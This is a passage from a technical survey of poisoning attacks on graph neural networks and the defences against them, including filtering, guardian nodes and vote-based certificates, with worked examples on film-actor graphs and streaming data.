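| Deletion by degree, no defence | 66.2 | 17.5 |
| Deletion by degree, T-SHIELD | 10.3 | 6.0 |
| Deletion by change in PageRank, no defence | 54.1 | 15.4 |
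| Deletion by change in PageRank, T-SHIELD | 9.6 | 6.1 |

With T-SHIELD, the model did far worse than with no defence, and its score on UCI was close to the roughly 5 expected from guessing. Pal and colleagues found that only about 30% of the links the filter removed were false. If LoReTTA replaced 30% of the training links, as its procedure implies, removing links at random would have been just as accurate. A filter also cannot restore the real links that the attacker deleted.

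The collapse is so large that the attack may not be the only cause. The comparison includes a score without an attack only for the undefended model, so we can't tell how well this version of T-SHIELD would have done without one. Against deletion by degree, an older defence based on a simplified matrix raised the score on UCI from 17.5 to 34.0 but lowered it on Wikipedia from 66.2 to 41.0.

### Adding protective nodes in advance

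Li and colleagues argue that an attacker on a changing graph can switch methods between updates, so a platform can't rely on recognising the last attack. In their defence, ADGNN, the platform adds its own "guardian" nodes before the attacker acts. These serve two purposes:

- Some interfere with the attacker's planning. The platform estimates which labelled nodes have the most influence on the predictions it wants to protect, and links guardians to them so that the attacker's surrogate gets their labels wrong and leads to poor attacks.
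- Others protect vulnerable nodes, which are those with few neighbours or with a narrow gap between the two most probable classes. Guardians give such a node more neighbours and strengthen its predicted class.

The platform chooses the guardians' links and features by following gradients, as an attacker would. When it trains its own model, it removes the guardians so that they don't spoil the training data.

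The experiments divided each graph into ten snapshots and trained a new model at each one, so they are among the closer approximations to a GNN under repeated attack. The attacker and the platform could each add nodes equal to 1% of the graph. The table shows accuracy in percent on Cora and on DBLP, a larger citation graph. GNAT is another method that repairs the graph after an attack.

| | Cora, Metattack | DBLP, Metattack | DBLP, TDGIA | DBLP, PRBCD |
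| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph convolutional network, no defence | 76.2 | 52.7 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| GNN-Jaccard | 79.3 | 56.2 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| GNAT | 83.8 | 57.1 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| ADGNN | 83.7 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 58.1 |

ADGNN scored 1.6 to 3.3 points higher than GNAT on DBLP but no higher on Cora under Metattack. The standard deviations on DBLP were about two points over three runs, so the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. Combining ADGNN with GNAT raised accuracy on DBLP under PRBCD to 59.2%. Keeping guardians from earlier snapshots worked better than removing them each time, which suits a graph that keeps growing.

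The attacker in these tests knows the platform's model, graph and labels. But the defence also seems to work only if the attacker does not recognise the guardians, since an attacker who did could delete them from a copy of the graph, as the platform does before training. In a public film database, the guardians would also be invented actors with invented credits, so the operator would have to falsify the records to protect them.

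### A guarantee from voting

All the defences so far could fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. A certificate avoids this by proving that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular prediction. One way to get such a proof is to divide the training data among many models and let them vote:

1. Choose a number of parts, such as 50, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns each item into a seemingly random number. The remainder after dividing this number by 50 decides which part the item goes into.
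2. Train one model on each part, with fixed random seeds so that the same data always give the same model.
3. Give the new input to all 50 models and choose the class with the most votes.
4. Calculate from the vote how many false items the result can withstand.

The proof works because a false item enters only one part, so it can corrupt only one model, however extreme the item is. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes.

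Suppose the models vote 32 to 18 for Action. Seven false items can switch at most seven votes, which makes the result 25 to 25. If the tie rule favours Action, the prediction stays the same. An eighth false item could make it 24 to 26. If ties favour Romance, the guarantee covers only six items. In general, the number of items it covers is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'\text{ wins a tie with }c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

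where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$. With $k$ models, $r$ can't exceed $k/2$ even if the vote is unanimous.

The part that an item goes into must not depend on any other item that might be false, because one false item could then move many others and change many models. Adding or deleting an item affects one part, but altering an item can affect two, because a change in its hash can move it from one part to another.

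Splitting the training data among many models works well when there is plenty of data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a result on CIFAR-10, where 50,000 training images were split among 1,000 models, 50 each. Half of the test predictions were both correct and guaranteed to withstand 392 false labels, a share known as certified accuracy.

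### Why dividing a graph fails

Gosch and colleagues show that the same method works poorly for node classification, because there are too few labels and links to divide. If 40% of the nodes in Cora-ML have labels and the operator divides those labels among 281 models, each model gets about four labels for seven classes. Even with 80 models, the vote was about 40% accurate on clean data, compared with 78.8% for one graph convolutional network trained on all the data.

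Partitioning also leaves each model with few links. Cora-ML has 7,981 links, so if they were split among 800 models, each model would have about ten for 2,810 nodes. A network that ignores links reaches 74.0% accuracy on this dataset, and false links cannot affect it. A certificate against false links is therefore no use if its certified accuracy is below 74.0%. With plain partitioning, accuracy fell below this level at about 30 parts, even without an attack.

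Their remedy, ST-GPA, lets each model create additional training data from its own part. To protect against false labels, it divides the labels but gives every model the whole graph, which it assumes to be clean. Each model first applies label propagation along the links, repeating

$$S^{(i+1)}=\alpha\,\tilde A\,S^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)\,Y.$$

Here $Y$ holds the known labels, each row of $S$ holds one node's class scores, $\tilde A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, and $\alpha=0.9$. The 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class become extra training examples. A GNN trained on the enlarged set then adds 50 more per class, and a final GNN trains on all the examples. Spreading the labels first works best because it needs no training, whereas a GNN learns little from ten labels.

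ST-GPA protects against false links by dividing the links among its models, while giving every model all the labels. Each model first trains a GNN on its few links, then adds synthetic links between nodes that this GNN most confidently places in the same class. It often adds more links than the original graph had. The model then trains a second GNN on the resulting graph and uses its predictions as votes.

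The proof still holds because no model uses anything from another model's part. A false label may lead to many wrong extra labels, but they all stay within one model.

### What ST-GPA can certify

ST-GPA restored the vote's accuracy on clean data to between 70% and 80% in most cases. In one comparison of three GNN designs, it reached about 80% when dividing labels, 76% when dividing links and 67% when dividing both. Certified accuracy also fell more slowly as the number of false items grew.

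The size of the guarantee still depends on the number of models. With 800 models, it can cover at most 400 changed links on Cora-ML, about the same as Metattack's usual 5% budget there, and it reaches that maximum only for nodes on which all the models agree. Protection against false labels and false links together is much weaker. On the smaller datasets, the operator could split the data into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions could withstand a single false item.

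Gosch and colleagues also attacked the 800 models with false links designed against a single graph convolutional network, and accuracy barely changed. Because the attack didn't target the vote, this result doesn't show how conservative the certificate is. Designing an attack against the vote would require differentiating through the training of hundreds of models.

ST-GPA also depends on linked nodes usually having the same class. In synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class and worked well when more than 70% did. The figure for Cora is 81%.

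Training takes longer but is feasible for labels. On an older graphics card, each of the 80 models for Cora-ML took 6.4 seconds to train, so all of them took about nine minutes. On the much larger ogbn-arxiv graph, each model took 41 seconds. Creating synthetic links takes too long on graphs of that size.

### Other certificates against poisoning

Another approach analyses the training itself instead of using voting. Training an infinitely wide neural network follows a known formula, which turns the attacker's two-level problem into one that a solver can handle. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues used this in 2025 to certify GNNs against false node features. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* extends the method to false labels. Its answer is exact for infinitely wide networks, but real networks have a finite width.

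Gosch and colleagues compared this exact label certificate with ST-GPA on a two-class version of Cora-ML. With 5% of the labels false, certified accuracy was 68.7% for the exact certificate and 66.5% for ST-GPA (standard deviation 17.8 points). With 10% false, the figures were 32.6% and 36.2%. If the two classes are about equally common, a model that always predicts the same class would do better than both methods with 10% false labels, because it would be right about half the time and false labels could not affect it.

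*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* also uses partitions and a vote. Its guarantee covers arbitrary changes to links, nodes and features, but not to labels. Gosch and colleagues, a competing group, tested the method using the paper's published code and data splits. In their tests, its certified accuracy against false links was lower than the accuracy of a network that ignores links.

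| Certificate | Protects against | Main limit or cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature certificate of 2025 | False node features | Holds only for infinitely wide networks |
| Exact label certificate | False labels | Infinitely wide networks, at most 100 to 200 training labels |
| Deterministic method of 2025 | False links, nodes and features | Weak for node classification, and memory limited the comparison to 60 parts |
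| ST-GPA | False labels, false links or both | Trains one model per part, and synthetic links take long on large graphs |

### Dividing the film graphs

A collection of separate graphs is easier to divide than one large graph, because each ego-network can stay intact, with its label, in a single part. The defence therefore covers any change to a graph or its genre. It also suits a stream, because when a new ego-network arrives, the operator updates only the model for its part.

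The drawback is that each model gets little data. Splitting the 1,000 graphs in IMDB-BINARY into 50 parts leaves each model only 20, and even 900 training graphs lead to only about 75% accuracy on this task. If 60% of the models vote for the right genre, the vote is 30 to 20 and the guarantee covers five false graphs. ST-GPA's synthetic links wouldn't help, because they join nodes of the same class and the people in a film graph have no classes. Extra labels might help if the operator had many unlabelled graphs, but a model trained on 20 graphs would mislabel many of them.

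The guarantee is stated in altered graphs, but a contributor submits film records. In the earlier example, one false credit in a film with a cast of five changed six ego-networks. If the operator hashes each graph by the name of its central actor, the six graphs stay in their parts but can corrupt up to six models. A 32-to-18 majority would survive one such record but might not survive a second. With a cast of ten, a single false credit changes 11 graphs, which exceeds the guarantee. Hashing by content would be worse, because each altered graph could move from one part to another, so six altered graphs could affect 12 models.

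The operator could instead divide the film records before building any graphs. Each model's ego-networks would then come only from its own share of the records, so one false record could corrupt only one model. But with 50 parts, each share would contain a fiftieth of the films, and most ego-networks would shrink to the cast of a single film. Plain partitioning fails on Cora-ML because of the same shortage of links.

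### A fixed budget against a steady supply

A certificate covers a fixed number of false items, but false items keep accumulating in a stream. Suppose one film graph in a hundred is false and every graph is assigned to one of 50 models at random. After 800 graphs, about eight false ones will have reached between seven and eight different models on average, which is enough to use up the guarantee of a 32 to 18 vote. An attacker who knows the hash function that assigns the graphs could send each false graph to a different model.

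If the operator never restarts training, the guarantee doesn't recover. The effect of an old false graph may fade as the model trains on clean ones, but the proof treats every model that has ever trained on a false graph as corrupted.

Retraining from scratch on only the most recent $N$ graphs would remove old poison from the count. But if a share $\epsilon$ of the stream is false, the window still contains about $\epsilon N$ false graphs. When a share $s$ of the $k$ models votes for the winner and the rest for one rival, the guarantee covers about $(s-\tfrac12)k$ false graphs. It therefore holds only if

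$$\frac Nk\le\frac{s-\tfrac12}{\epsilon}.$$

The left side is the number of graphs each model trains on. If 1% of the stream is false, this number is at most 50 even if the vote is unanimous, and at most ten if 60% of the models agree. A longer window doesn't help, because the share of false graphs stays the same. Bose and colleagues' limit on long-run harm does allow for a constant share of false items, but it applies to simple averages and linear classifiers, not to GNNs.
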